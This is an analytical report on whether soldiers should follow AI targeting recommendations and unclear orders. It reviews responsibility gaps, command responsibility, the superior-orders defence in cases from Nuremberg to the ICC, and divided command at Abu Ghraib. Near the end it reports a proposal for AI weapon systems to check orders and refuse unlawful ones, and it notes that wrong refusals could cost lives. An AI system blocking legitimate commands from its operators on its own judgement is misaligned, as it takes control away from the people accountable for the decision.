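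An AI system's advice has psychological force if soldiers find it hard to ignore, but that does not give them a duty to follow it. It has institutional force if the army punishes people who ignore it, and normative force only if soldiers ought to follow it. A very accurate system might pass Raz's test of authority if soldiers generally did better by following it. But its output binds a soldier as an order only if an officer with the right to do so has ordered the soldier to follow it. If the soldier cannot find out who gave that order, the chain of command is unclear.

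Sparrow and Henschke consider two objections to putting soldiers under the command of machines. The first, from Kant, is that machines cannot respect people as more than tools. The second is that power is arbitrary when whatever holds it cannot give reasons or ask for them. They reply that soldiers already serve larger purposes under human superiors who might not explain their orders, and that soldiers consented to this when they enlisted.

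That is a good reply to a soldier who complains about the risk to her own life. It is less convincing when the order is to kill other people, who did not enlist in her army. Human superiors can also be made to explain themselves afterwards, which is partly why secret orders are tolerable. Sparrow and Henschke suspect something is wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths, but they think the case for such teams is strong because the teams would win battles and save friendly soldiers.

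### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

If software chose the target and the attack killed a family, it may be hard to say who is to blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems due, although no one meets the usual conditions for it. Oimann and Salatino (2025) credit Andreas Matthias with introducing the term in 2004 for autonomous machines, and Robert Sparrow with later applying the idea to weapons. The gap arises because a machine is not a moral agent, and the people around a machine that learns and adapts may lack the control or knowledge that blame requires.

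Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* reconstructs Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons. If such a weapon committed a war crime, Sparrow argues, we could not justly blame its engineers, the commander who sent it or the machine itself. But the rules of *jus in bello* require someone to be responsible for unjustified killing. Sparrow concludes that no autonomous weapon can satisfy these rules, however well it performs.

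The argument is weaker for decision-support software because a person still decides whether to attack, and the lieutenant could have held her fire. The greater danger may be that everyone blames her because she was the last person who could have stopped the attack. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

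Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a troublesome pipe.

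Three Mile Island also counts against assuming a responsibility gap whenever the person nearest the machine is not to blame, since several people further away were partly to blame. If the lieutenant fires because of a bad recommendation, blame may likewise belong to an official who approved the software without testing it in towns, or to a commander who allowed only 20 seconds to check each target. Devitt calls soldiers whom an army puts in this position "cooked apples", as opposed to "bad apples", who commit crimes deliberately. She expects the public to punish the cooked apples anyway.

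Soldiers may also blame themselves. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues in the theoretical study *Conscientious Centaurs* that people who work closely with an autonomous weapon may come to feel morally responsible for what it does, much as commanders feel responsible for their troops. Filler worries that leaders may react the opposite way, because layers of software can serve as a "moral car wash" that lets them see a killing as technically authorized and not as their own act. Neither reaction would show who was responsible. Both could occur in the same army, and the people with the least control would then feel the most guilt.

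### Passing responsibility up the chain

One reply to Sparrow is to hold commanders responsible for AI roughly as they are already responsible for their troops. Oimann and Salatino summarize the doctrine of command responsibility as holding superiors liable if they have actual control over a subordinate, know or have reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and fail to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting both this doctrine and liability for accessories to a crime.

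Command responsibility applies imperfectly to AI because nobody can punish software, and if nobody understands a system, its commander may have no warning of a particular mistake. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, commanders already have to exercise command responsibility for AI target recommendations that they did not produce.

Schieman answers that a commander's responsibility begins well before the attack, when the commander judges who or what is fit to do the killing. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who told a mental health screening four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. The army left him on duty, and he and several others raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her family. Green was to blame for his crimes, but Schieman thinks his superiors were too, because they had ample evidence that he was unfit to be a soldier. A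 commander who deploys a system with known weaknesses fails in a similar way.

Schieman's example of doing this properly is the Captor, a US Navy mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine could not judge whether sinking the submarine was justified, so commanders had to decide when and where to lay it so that it would endanger few civilian ships and attack submarines only during hostilities. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness" to the complaint that it is unfair to blame commanders for what a machine does.

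Oimann and Salatino doubt that this closes the gap completely. They distinguish responsibility for deploying a machine from responsibility for the outcome. A commander can take responsibility for the deployment, but when a human subordinate kills wrongly, the subordinate is also responsible for the killing itself, and a machine cannot take that share. They also mention Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who reject the assumption that people must deserve as much total blame when a machine kills as when a human does. This seems right, because a careless accident deserves less blame than a deliberate murder with the same result, and nobody looks for someone to take the difference.

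Command responsibility does not automatically reduce the lieutenant's own responsibility, but it could make her reliance on the software more reasonable. If she knows that a commander has tested the software, limited its use and agreed to answer for it, she has a better excuse for trusting it than if everyone above her is trusting someone else's software.

### Deciding in advance

A commander cannot examine each choice if a system makes hundreds a minute. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that the commander could do the thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive". She models this on the advance care directives that patients use to state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

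The commander would first simulate many scenarios with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that people could follow them. The directive would then set out the conditions in which the system may operate, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function. Devitt holds that the commander is responsible only if he or she decides freely, has the relevant facts and can understand them. A commander who signed after seeing only favourable tests would not meet these conditions.

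Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that people planned for, and war is no more predictable. She replies that engineers can limit what a machine does, and that its side of the agreement will not change. This makes the machine more predictable, but the enemy may still do something that no simulation included. Patients also make decisions about their own bodies, whereas the people in the building have not agreed to anything.

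Still, a directive could help the lieutenant. She cannot check why the software chose this building, but she could check whether the directive covers inhabited towns and whether it forbids attacks where observers have seen children. If it covers only tanks in open country, she has a good reason to refuse, even if the software is usually accurate.

### How much someone has to understand

Filler proposes the stricter condition that people must not use a system, however sophisticated, unless they can reliably understand it in the context where they want to use it. He therefore thinks a simpler but more predictable system may be preferable. Commanders who authorize a system they do not understand are to blame for what follows, because they have ignored their duty to minimize harm.

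How strict Filler's requirement is depends on what he means by understanding. He says that commanders must know how and why a system produces a recommendation, which might rule out most systems that learn from large amounts of data. But he also defines the necessary "epistemic competence" as enough understanding to trust a system to the right degree, including knowledge of its training data, blind spots and typical failures. A commander could know all this without being able to explain why the software ranked one building above another. *Controlling Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, goes further by linking permission for combat use to clear, explainable reasoning.

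Filler's less demanding condition seems more reasonable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do and to whom. But a trial on adults may not show what a drug does to infants. In Filler's similar military example, software trained in cities learns to treat as hostile some behaviour that is ordinary in the countryside. The software would be working as designed, and the fault would lie with the people who used it there without checking. The captain should therefore be able to say where the software works and where it fails, even if he cannot explain this particular recommendation.

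### When the software makes fewer mistakes

The best argument for obeying an unexplained recommendation is that the software is more accurate than the soldier, so her insistence on understanding it would lead to more deaths. Filler accepts part of this argument. He says that a commander who chooses a familiar human process over a system that better distinguishes combatants from civilians also has dirty hands, because the commander accepts avoidable deaths.

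Suppose half of 1,000 buildings are military targets and half are civilian. The software classifies 96% of each kind correctly, the lieutenant classifies 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Civilian buildings attacked | Military targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the lieutenant | 50 | 50 |
| Follow the software | 20 | 20 |
| Attack only if both agree | 2 | 68 |

If the operator must choose between following the software and following her own judgement, she should follow the software, which is right about 73% of the time when they disagree. She could also follow the software but veto strikes on buildings she judges to be civilian. Compared with always following the software, this spares 18 civilian buildings and misses 48 more military targets. Whether that is better depends on how many people are in the civilian buildings and how dangerous the missed targets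 are. If the same things caused her to misjudge all 20 civilian buildings that the software misjudged, her veto would spare none of them.

An average error rate is also a poor guide to an unusual case. If the lieutenant has just seen children go into the building, she needs to know the software's error rate for buildings that children have entered, which may be much higher than 4%. On Renzo's account, she should presume that she may leave out considerations her superior was supposed to have weighed. But nobody can tell her whether the recommendation took the children into account, so she has no basis for leaving them out. She should report what she saw and, unless waiting would be too dangerous, hold her fire until someone has considered it.

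The software's confidence score cannot settle whether an operator should obey a command they do not understand. Devitt describes a sensor that is 95% confident it has detected an enemy truck when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs. The figure reflects how well the image fits the model, which may not match the real world. In her other chapter, she mentions a medical system that learned to predict serious Covid-19 partly from whether patients were lying down during their scans. Such a system may do well in tests but fail where healthy patients lie down too.

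Accurate software can most easily replace a soldier's judgement when the question has a factual answer and people can check the results. Sparrow and Henschke note that in some battles every enemy tank or submarine is a legitimate target, so the software only has to identify it. Software can also estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but Filler argues that a human must judge whether those deaths are proportionate to the military advantage, or what the loss of a religious site would mean. Software trained to predict what experienced officers would decide might do so very reliably, but it would also reproduce any mistakes those officers shared, and someone would still have to decide whether to accept its answer.

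### Losing the judgement needed to disagree

A veto is useful only if the lieutenant can still judge well. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that relying on AI may gradually weaken this ability. They draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well, by exercising it. An officer who spends the day accepting recommendations gets little practice in making her own decisions, so her judgement may decline even if every recommendation is better than the decision she would have made. Filler has a similar worry about moral judgement.

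Neither work measures the decline. Ringquist and Thompson discuss the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza, but explicitly leave aside whether its leaders' judgement suffered. Their argument is plausible because many skills fade without practice, but the loss is not inevitable. An officer who no longer has to identify vehicles might use the time to think harder about civilians. But her superiors would have to let her use the time that way, and the main attraction of these systems is often speed.

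If the lieutenant's accuracy in the invented example fell from 90% to 70%, requiring her and the software to agree before an attack would still spare 14 of the 20 civilian buildings that the software alone would attack. But it would miss 144 more military targets than following the software alone, compared with 48 more when her accuracy was 90%. Her commanders would then have a stronger reason to remove her veto, which would give her even less practice. Her veto would also stop sparing any of those buildings if she began to agree with whatever the software recommended.

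Ringquist and Thompson want officers trained to avoid overreliance on AI without rejecting it, since ignoring a useful tool can also be imprudent. Staff would plan operations both with and without AI, partly because they will sometimes lose access to it. An army that skips this training bears much of the blame if its soldiers can no longer recognize a bad recommendation. Devitt's account would excuse a soldier who never had the chance to learn, but not one who avoided the training.

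## What courts and legal codes say about following orders

Criminal courts also have to decide what a soldier knew and could have found out, and they did so long before armies used software to recommend targets. The superior orders defence is the plea that the accused should go free or be punished less because a superior ordered the act. A court that accepts it may be excusing the soldier without justifying what she did.

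### A captain who trusted the president

During an undeclared naval war with France at the end of the 1790s, the US Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's orders also covered ships coming from them. Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish*, which was coming from a French port and turned out to be Danish. According to FindLaw, the trial judge returned the ship but refused to award damages, because Little had probable cause to think it was American. An appeal court disagreed about damages, because the law did not allow even an American ship to be captured on that voyage.

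In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages even though he had followed government orders. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted in his opinion, which appears in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 11*, that he had at first thought the owner should claim against the government instead. His colleagues persuaded him that instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass".

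Marshall's first view was close to Benbaji's idea that responsibility can pass from a soldier to the state, and the court rejected it. Captain Little knew who was in command, but Adams had no power to give this order, so Adams's office did not protect Little. The case was only about money, though, and a captain who has to pay for a reasonable mistake does not necessarily deserve punishment for it.

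### Lifeboats, Nuremberg and My Lai

In the summer of 1918, a German submarine commander named Patzig torpedoed the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, against the German Admiralty's policy. According to Quimbee's *In re Dithmar & Boldt*, he believed the enemy was using hospital ships for military purposes. He then ordered his crew to fire on the survivors' lifeboats. Patzig disappeared after the war, so in 1921 the German supreme court at Leipzig tried two of his lieutenants, Dithmar and Boldt. The judges held that a subordinate is liable if he knew an order was illegal, and that these men could not have doubted that this one was. The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921) reported that the court convicted them of manslaughter instead of murder because it found they had fired on the impulse of the moment. Each received a four-year sentence, but both soon escaped.

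The Leipzig test would have protected a lieutenant who did not know that his orders were unlawful. The Doughboy Foundation's *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever* therefore goes too far in crediting the judgment with establishing that following orders was not a legitimate defence.

The Allies adopted a stricter rule for the German leaders they tried at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. Under the tribunal's charter, superior orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, but the judges could treat them as a reason to reduce his punishment. The judges sentenced 12 of the 22 defendants to death and seven to prison, and acquitted three. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel pleaded that he had followed Hitler's orders. The judges thought his crimes too shocking for those orders to justify a lighter sentence, and the Allies hanged him.

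*Historical Origins of International Criminal Law* (2015) attributes international tribunals' refusal of the superior-orders defence to the seriousness of the crimes and the seniority of the defendants. Nuremberg is therefore a poor guide to what a junior officer should have known. In a later Nuremberg trial, excerpted by Mazal Library, the tribunal cited the *Llandovery Castle* case as a German precedent. It also observed that the defendants had opposed other orders they disagreed with, but not Hitler's order for mass killing, because they believed in it.

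On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said his company commander had ordered him to kill everyone there. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) includes the judge's instructions to the members of Calley's court-martial. They had to consider whether he was acting under such orders and, if so, whether he knew they were unlawful, given his rank, education, training and experience. Even if he did not know, he was guilty if a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The members convicted him of murdering 22 people and of assaulting a child with intent to murder. In 1973 an appeal court upheld the conviction, ruling that anyone, however unintelligent, ought to have seen that such an order was illegal. The army reduced his life sentence to ten years,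 and he served about three, mostly under house arrest.

### When an order is manifestly unlawful

A manifestly unlawful order is one whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person. The Israeli judges who tried Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, described the unlawfulness as flying above the order like a black flag. *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Mark Osiel, who names three things that make the illegality obvious: the moral gravity of the act, the irregular way in which the order was given, and the clarity of the law against it. The soldier does not have to assess the tactical situation, because the act would be a crime in any situation. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war gives firing on shipwrecked people and killing defenceless captives as examples.

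If a stranger on a failing radio told the lieutenant to shoot prisoners, the irregularity would be one more sign that the order was criminal. But irregularity alone does not make it a crime to fire on a building. The order may be lawful if only gunmen are inside. If she has seen children go in, its lawfulness may depend on how many people are there and what her side would gain. A test meant for obvious crimes gives her little help in judging that.

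Past cases do not help a soldier much either. Osiel found that prosecutors tend to bring only the easiest cases, those involving obvious atrocities. The courts can therefore teach her that she must not shoot people in lifeboats, but they offer very little guidance about buildings that might be legitimate targets. The lack of prosecutions in doubtful cases does not show that the soldiers involved acted lawfully.

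*The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares several national rules, which also differ. Canadian soldiers must refuse orders that would shock the conscience of every reasonable person. German soldiers should not carry out orders that violate human dignity or are of no use to the service. Australian soldiers who receive an ambiguous order should ask for clarification and, if they cannot get it, follow the law of armed conflict. The Australian rule would fit the lieutenant's situation if the captain told her to "clear the building" and the radio then went dead.

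### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows superior orders to excuse a soldier only under certain conditions. Ceccaroni (2026), in *Neither Heroes nor Perpetrators*, calls this kind of rule conditional liability. Article 33 was a compromise, as the German foreign ministry official Fin-Jasper Langmack describes in Articles of War's *Superior Orders*. Some states wanted no such defence, while others, chiefly the United States, wanted to protect soldiers who have to obey quickly and cannot be sure what is legal.

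Under the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, the accused must satisfy every part of the test:

1. **There was an order.** A government or a superior, military or civilian, must have given it.
2. **The accused had to obey that superior.** She must have been under a legal obligation to obey the orders of "the Government or the superior in question".
3. **She did not know that the order was unlawful.** This concerns what she actually knew.
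4. **The order was not manifestly unlawful.** Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence is mainly useful against charges of war crimes.

The ICC first ruled on Article 33 in June 2024, in the case of Al Hassan. He had been the de facto chief of the Islamic Police in Timbuktu, Mali, while armed Islamist groups controlled the city in 2012 and 2013, according to the International Crimes Database. The court convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity and later sentenced him to ten years. The judges found that his lawyers had done nothing to support the plea of superior orders, but they discussed it in the last pages of the 822-page judgment.

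The judges held that the defence is open only to people who commit a crime, not to those who assist or contribute to one. Langmack objects that a soldier ordered to organize supplies from a distant command centre may find it even harder to tell that she is helping with a crime. They also held that an order to commit a war crime is manifestly unlawful whenever the same conduct is a crime against humanity. Langmack replies that some crimes against humanity, such as certain unlawful detentions, are not obvious without detailed factual and legal knowledge.

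### A mistake about who is in command

The requirement of a legal obligation to obey could defeat the lieutenant's defence before a court considered what she knew. If the man on the radio was an impostor, she had no legal obligation to obey him, so on the plain wording of Article 33 she has no defence of superior orders, however convincing he was. The same problem could arise if he was a real captain with no authority over her platoon.

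This requirement makes sense if it refers to a general duty to obey a particular superior. The lieutenant has such a duty towards her captain, even if one of his orders turns out to be unlawful. States that opposed the defence argued along the lines that nobody could ever meet the requirement, since soldiers have no legal duty to carry out an unlawful order.

Orders from a rebel commander are a harder case, because some commentators think that only a state's officials can create a legal obligation to obey. Langmack infers that the ICC judges disagreed, because they considered the defence for a member of an armed group. He thinks they were right, since such groups also place people in a hierarchy and punish disobedience. This inference about the judges' view is rather weak, because they had already found no support for the plea. If it is correct, a soldier who served the losing government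 in a civil war might still have a defence. Like the old English rule about serving the king in possession, that defence would excuse her without showing that her commanders had any right to command.

An honest mistake about authority would probably require a different defence. Vallini (2026) argues in *Guidance orders coercive orders* that orders never justify a crime but may sometimes excuse one through a mistake of fact, a mistake of law or duress. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence only if the accused therefore lacked the intention or knowledge that the crime requires. The lieutenant did not intend to attack civilians if she believed the impostor's claim that only gunmen were in the building. But if she knew that only families were inside, her mistake about his identity would not change what she intended to do.

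An honest mistake about the target therefore protects her much better than an honest mistake about the chain of command. Judges could treat a reasonable belief in a superior's authority as equivalent to a legal obligation to obey him, but that would stretch the words of Article 33.

American courts-martial allow a broader defence. Obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The rules do not also require that the accused was legally obliged to obey. According to the official commentary, a soldier who carries out a lawful order is justified, while one who carries out an unlawful order may be excused.

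An order can be unlawful simply because the person who gave it had no authority to do so. In 2010 a military appeal court considered the case of Smith, a dog handler who had used his dog to frighten detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The court found no evidence that anyone had ordered this, and said that the order he alleged would not have come from a competent authority anyway. It held that even a reasonable belief cannot make an unlawful order lawful. The lieutenant who believed a convincing impostor might therefore have an excuse but not a justification, although prosecutors might argue that she had received no order at all.

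If she refused to fire, she would have a different kind of protection. To convict her of wilfully disobeying a superior officer, American prosecutors must prove that the captain was her superior and that she actually knew it. If two superiors gave her conflicting orders and she could not obey both, under a 1969 decision they could not prosecute her for obeying one. The Orders Project contrasts this with a 1988 case in which a serviceman who obeyed neither order and stayed in bed had no defence. American law therefore gives her some protection for waiting when she doubts who is in command.

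### Orders backed by threats

A soldier can act under duress even if the person threatening him has no authority to command him. In July 1995, Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot hundreds of Muslim men captured after the fall of Srebrenica. He said that when he refused, his superiors told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He pleaded guilty before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 1997 its appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Erdemović eventually received a five-year sentence. Ceccaroni contrasts this approach with exceptional earlier cases that were more lenient.

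The Rome Statute leaves more room for the defence of duress. According to *The Defences of Duress and Mistake of Law* (Armed Groups and International Law, 2025), the accused must face an imminent threat of death or serious injury, respond in a necessary and reasonable way, and not cause more harm than she is trying to avoid. She also loses the defence if she voluntarily put herself in that position. A majority of the judges rejected Al Hassan's plea of duress. A soldier who killed dozens of people to save her own life could hardly meet the harm condition, unless perhaps others would have killed them anyway.

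### Soldiers who think the war is illegal

The law on responsibility for going to war is close to the traditional division between leaders and soldiers. Under the Rome Statute, only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression. Ordinary soldiers answer for war crimes, whichever side started the war. A 1956 US Army manual told soldiers that war crimes were normally the only international crimes they needed to worry about.

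A soldier may be prosecuted for refusing to fight in an illegal war, even if he could not be prosecuted for fighting in it. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal and his orders there would be too. At his court-martial, the military judge treated this as a political question and would not let him argue it. The trial ended in a mistrial in 2007. In *Watada v. Head* (2008), a federal court barred the army from retrying him on most of the charges, including missing his deployment, because the Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. He avoided prison on procedural grounds, and no court decided whether he was right about the war. Grimal and Pollard report that he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge, the worst an officer can receive without a conviction.

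American military courts had taken this position before. In 2001 they upheld the conviction of a soldier named New, who had refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. They did not decide whether the president could constitutionally send him there. In 1995 they held that Huet-Vaughn, who had refused to serve in the Gulf War, could not use her moral objections as a defence to desertion. They said the duty to disobey applies only to an order to commit a plainly criminal act.

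Germany's Federal Administrative Court was more sympathetic in 2005 to a major who had refused to work on a military software project because it might support the war in Iraq. The court had serious doubts about the war's legality and held that his constitutional freedom of conscience entitled him to other work. He was asking for a different desk job, which an army can arrange far more easily than it can replace a lieutenant in combat.

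Under American law, soldiers thus do not have to answer for the decision to go to war, but they also cannot get a court to review it.

### Presuming that orders are lawful

American soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless they know otherwise, and they need not search it for doubtful points of law. The presumption does not cover plainly criminal orders. But a soldier who refuses an order because of a less obvious defect takes a considerable risk, since a military judge will decide afterwards whether it was lawful. If it was, the soldier could face up to five years in prison, or a death sentence in wartime. The official commentary suggests that the members of the court-martial, who decide other questions of fact, might decide instead of the judge when the only dispute is whether the person who gave the order held a certain position.

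Two lawyers proposed changes in early 2026, after American strikes on alleged drug boats and a video in which six members of Congress urged troops to refuse illegal orders. Maurer, a retired army lawyer, wants Congress to define an unlawful order. His definition covers any order that:

- directs a crime or another breach of law;
- violates the rights of the person who receives it;
- exceeds the authority of the person who gives it;
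- is contrary to the Constitution; or
- is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to serve a valid military purpose.

He would also make it an offence to issue or pass on such an order knowingly or recklessly, or to neglect a duty to disobey one. A soldier could not presume that an order was lawful just because of the superior's rank, because the task was routine or because she trusted the superior's judgement. People in authority would have to take reasonable steps to check an order when its legality was seriously uncertain.

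Maurer's definition would help the lieutenant explain why she doubted an order from a captain with no authority over her. But combined with a duty to disobey, it may require too much of her. "Clear the building" could be unlawful simply because it is vague, and lawyers may disagree for years about whether a president has exceeded his powers. Maurer keeps the defence for soldiers who could not reasonably have known that an order was unlawful, so she would probably escape punishment. He does not expect President Trump to accept the changes.

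In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle instead proposes giving soldiers a right to refuse orders that they honestly and reasonably believe exceed the legal powers of the person giving them, including orders to take part in a war of aggression or one that lacks the constitutionally required approval. Courts would have to rule on soldiers' claims. Nohle argues that since Nuremberg the law has held soldiers responsible for doing wrong without giving them a matching right to do what is lawful.

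Nohle responds to the worry that a right to refuse would make armies fall apart by arguing that soldiers fight mainly out of loyalty to one another, and that people tend to obey too much rather than too little. Those are reasons to expect few refusals, but even a few in a small specialist unit could stop an operation. A right to refuse still seems fairer to a junior officer than a duty to refuse, because she would not risk punishment for failing to notice that a war was illegal. It would also let her take back some responsibility for the war's ends, at least when a court could later tell her whether her doubts were reasonable.

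### Orders that rely on software

The duty to disobey still applies when an order rests on an AI system's assessment. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, applies Australian law, which protects service members who obey an unlawful order if they did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that it was unlawful. He argues that soldiers need to recognize that orders based on AI assessments may be unlawful and be willing to question them. They should be able to check the system's output before anyone issues an order, for instance against ground, aerial or satellite observations, but they do not need to understand the system deeply.

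This advice is sensible for a headquarters that has time to follow it. The lieutenant can compare the order with what she sees, but she probably has no satellite pictures. An order to attack a building on a faulty list sounds the same as an order to attack one on an accurate list, so it is unlikely to be manifestly unlawful. A court would probably excuse her unless she had seen something that contradicted the order.

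If other judges follow the Al Hassan ruling, an analyst who helped prepare the list and is accused of knowingly assisting a crime could not plead superior orders, while the soldier who fired could. This difference would be hard to defend, especially if the analyst had also been told to trust the software. The analyst could still argue that he did not know he was assisting a crime.

Grimal and Pollard ask whether an AI system might itself give orders. They imagine a fighter aircraft telling its pilot to take a shot, and wonder whether the pilot should face a court-martial for ignoring it, or whether the aircraft should outrank the pilot. They leave the question open. Current American law does not seem to recognise orders from an AI system, because the offences of disobedience concern orders from officers and other members of the armed forces. Article 33 likewise refers to orders from a government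 or a superior.

They mainly discuss whether an AI system should refuse orders, and they think it should. They propose a series of checks. The system would first authenticate the order, then assess whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. Finally, it would compare the order with treaties and the army's own rules. If the order failed a check, the system could warn the person who gave it, reject it but accept a similar one later, or reject it and block similar orders. For a nuclear launch, they prefer a warning, which leaves the final decision to people. They think such checks might have stopped the American warship *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

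Software has no legal duty to obey, so it cannot commit insubordination. The legal questions would concern the people who installed it and those who overrode it. A commander who ignored a correct warning would find it harder to claim that he did not know an attack was unlawful. A wrong refusal could lead to deaths if it left a platoon without support.

The authentication check has the same weakness as the lieutenant's call to headquarters. A valid code cannot show which of two rival governments the captain is entitled to serve, so someone would have to decide in advance whose codes the system should accept.

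## Case reports of doubtful or divided command

Real soldiers have had most of the lieutenant's doubts about who is in command. The best-documented case comes from a prison where two American brigades shared authority over the same guards.

### Two brigades at Abu Ghraib

In the autumn of 2003, American guards at Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad, beat detainees, kept them naked for days and photographed them in sexual poses. The guards' company belonged to the 800th Military Police Brigade, under Brigadier General Janis Karpinski. Most of the interrogators worked for the 205th Military Intelligence Brigade, under Colonel Thomas Pappas. *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, Major General Antonio Taguba's report of early 2004, describes how the two brigades shared the prison.

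On 19 November 2003, Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez's headquarters in Baghdad made Pappas responsible for the prison and put him in command of the base around it. The order also placed the units there under his brigade's "tactical control" for securing detainees and protecting the base. Tactical control lets a commander direct a unit's movements only as far as a task requires, while the unit's own superiors keep all other authority over it. The guards therefore answered to Pappas for some purposes and to Karpinski for others, and the order did not specify which of them decided how guards should treat a prisoner between interrogations.

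In an interview with Taguba (U.S. Army, 2004), Pappas said there were "dual lines of command" for detention. He understood that he was fully responsible for detention, but he left the guards' battalion to run the prison. The battalion also took guidance from Karpinski's brigade. He had suggested that Karpinski transfer a group of guards to him so that everyone dealing with the prisoners under interrogation would have the same superior. She liked the idea but did not have enough people. He said the guards were still confused as late as 11 January about who was responsible for guarding the prison. Taguba found that neither brigade paid much attention to the order, and that both commanders behaved as if Karpinski's brigade were still in charge of the detainees.

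Senior officials could not explain the arrangement either. When members of Congress asked in May 2004 who had been in charge, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that responsibility had "shifted over a period of time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leadership Central to Prison Inquiry*. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2004) reported that General Taguba told the Senate the intelligence brigade had gained authority over the guards, while Stephen Cambone, the undersecretary of defense for intelligence, said the military police had kept authority over handling detainees. The guards could hardly have been expected to understand who had authority when these two officials contradicted each other.

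Yet the order of 19 November cannot have caused most of the abuse. Almost every witness told Taguba that the serious crimes took place in late October and early November, before Pappas took over the base. The guards were already confused about whose wishes to follow, but for less formal reasons.

### What the guards knew

Sergeant Javal Davis, one of the accused guards, told investigators that the wing for prisoners of interest to military intelligence had "different rules", which he had never seen in writing. He said that intelligence staff had urged other guards to "loosen this guy up for us" and had praised the results. Asked why he had not reported the abuse, he said that the wing belonged to military intelligence, which seemed to approve, and that he assumed someone would have spoken up if the guards were breaking the rules.

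Davis had an obvious motive for blaming the interrogators, and interrogators who spoke to the Los Angeles Times denied encouraging abuse, though they admitted asking guards to isolate prisoners or keep them awake. Some of the worst incidents may have been unrelated to intelligence, since guards had brought the victims in after an alleged riot, and at least two of the victims said they were never interrogated at Abu Ghraib. Taguba nevertheless concluded that interrogators had asked guards to set physical and mental conditions for questioning, which army regulations did not allow. He found no direct evidence that guards took part in the interrogations.

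A second army inquiry, *Investigation of Intelligence Activities At Abu Ghraib* (Jones and Fay), examined the role of intelligence personnel and counted 44 alleged incidents of abuse. In 16 of them, these personnel had requested, encouraged or condoned abuse by the guards, or witnesses alleged that they had. No one had officially approved the abuse. The inquiry separated deliberate violence and sexual abuse from acts that resulted from confusion about law or policy.

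No superior in either brigade could have authorized the guards to pile up naked prisoners and jump on them, so a guard could know this was forbidden without knowing who was in command. Uncertainty about command is a better excuse for less obviously wrong acts, such as waking a prisoner every few hours. Pappas had given his interrogators the written rules on what they could do, but he told Taguba that nobody had given the rules to the guards. Interrogators probably handed their sleep plans to whichever guard was at the entrance, and no formal system sent the plans through the guards' own superiors. A guard who received a plan had no good way to tell whether it was within the rules.

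A guard in doubt could still ask for a written order. Specialist Jason Kennel said that intelligence staff told guards to remove prisoners' mattresses, sheets and clothes, and that he replied that "they needed to give me paperwork". He later learned that guards were not allowed to embarrass prisoners. Such a request is a useful check when authority is unclear, because it takes a guard little effort and makes someone put their name to the instruction.

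Taguba commended William Kimbro, a navy dog handler who refused to take part in improper interrogations despite heavy pressure from intelligence staff. He also commended Specialist Joseph Darby, who gave military investigators evidence against members of his own company. Lieutenant David Sutton stopped an incident of abuse and reported it. Two other battalions of Karpinski's brigade ran their detention sites well, one with little or no guidance from her headquarters.

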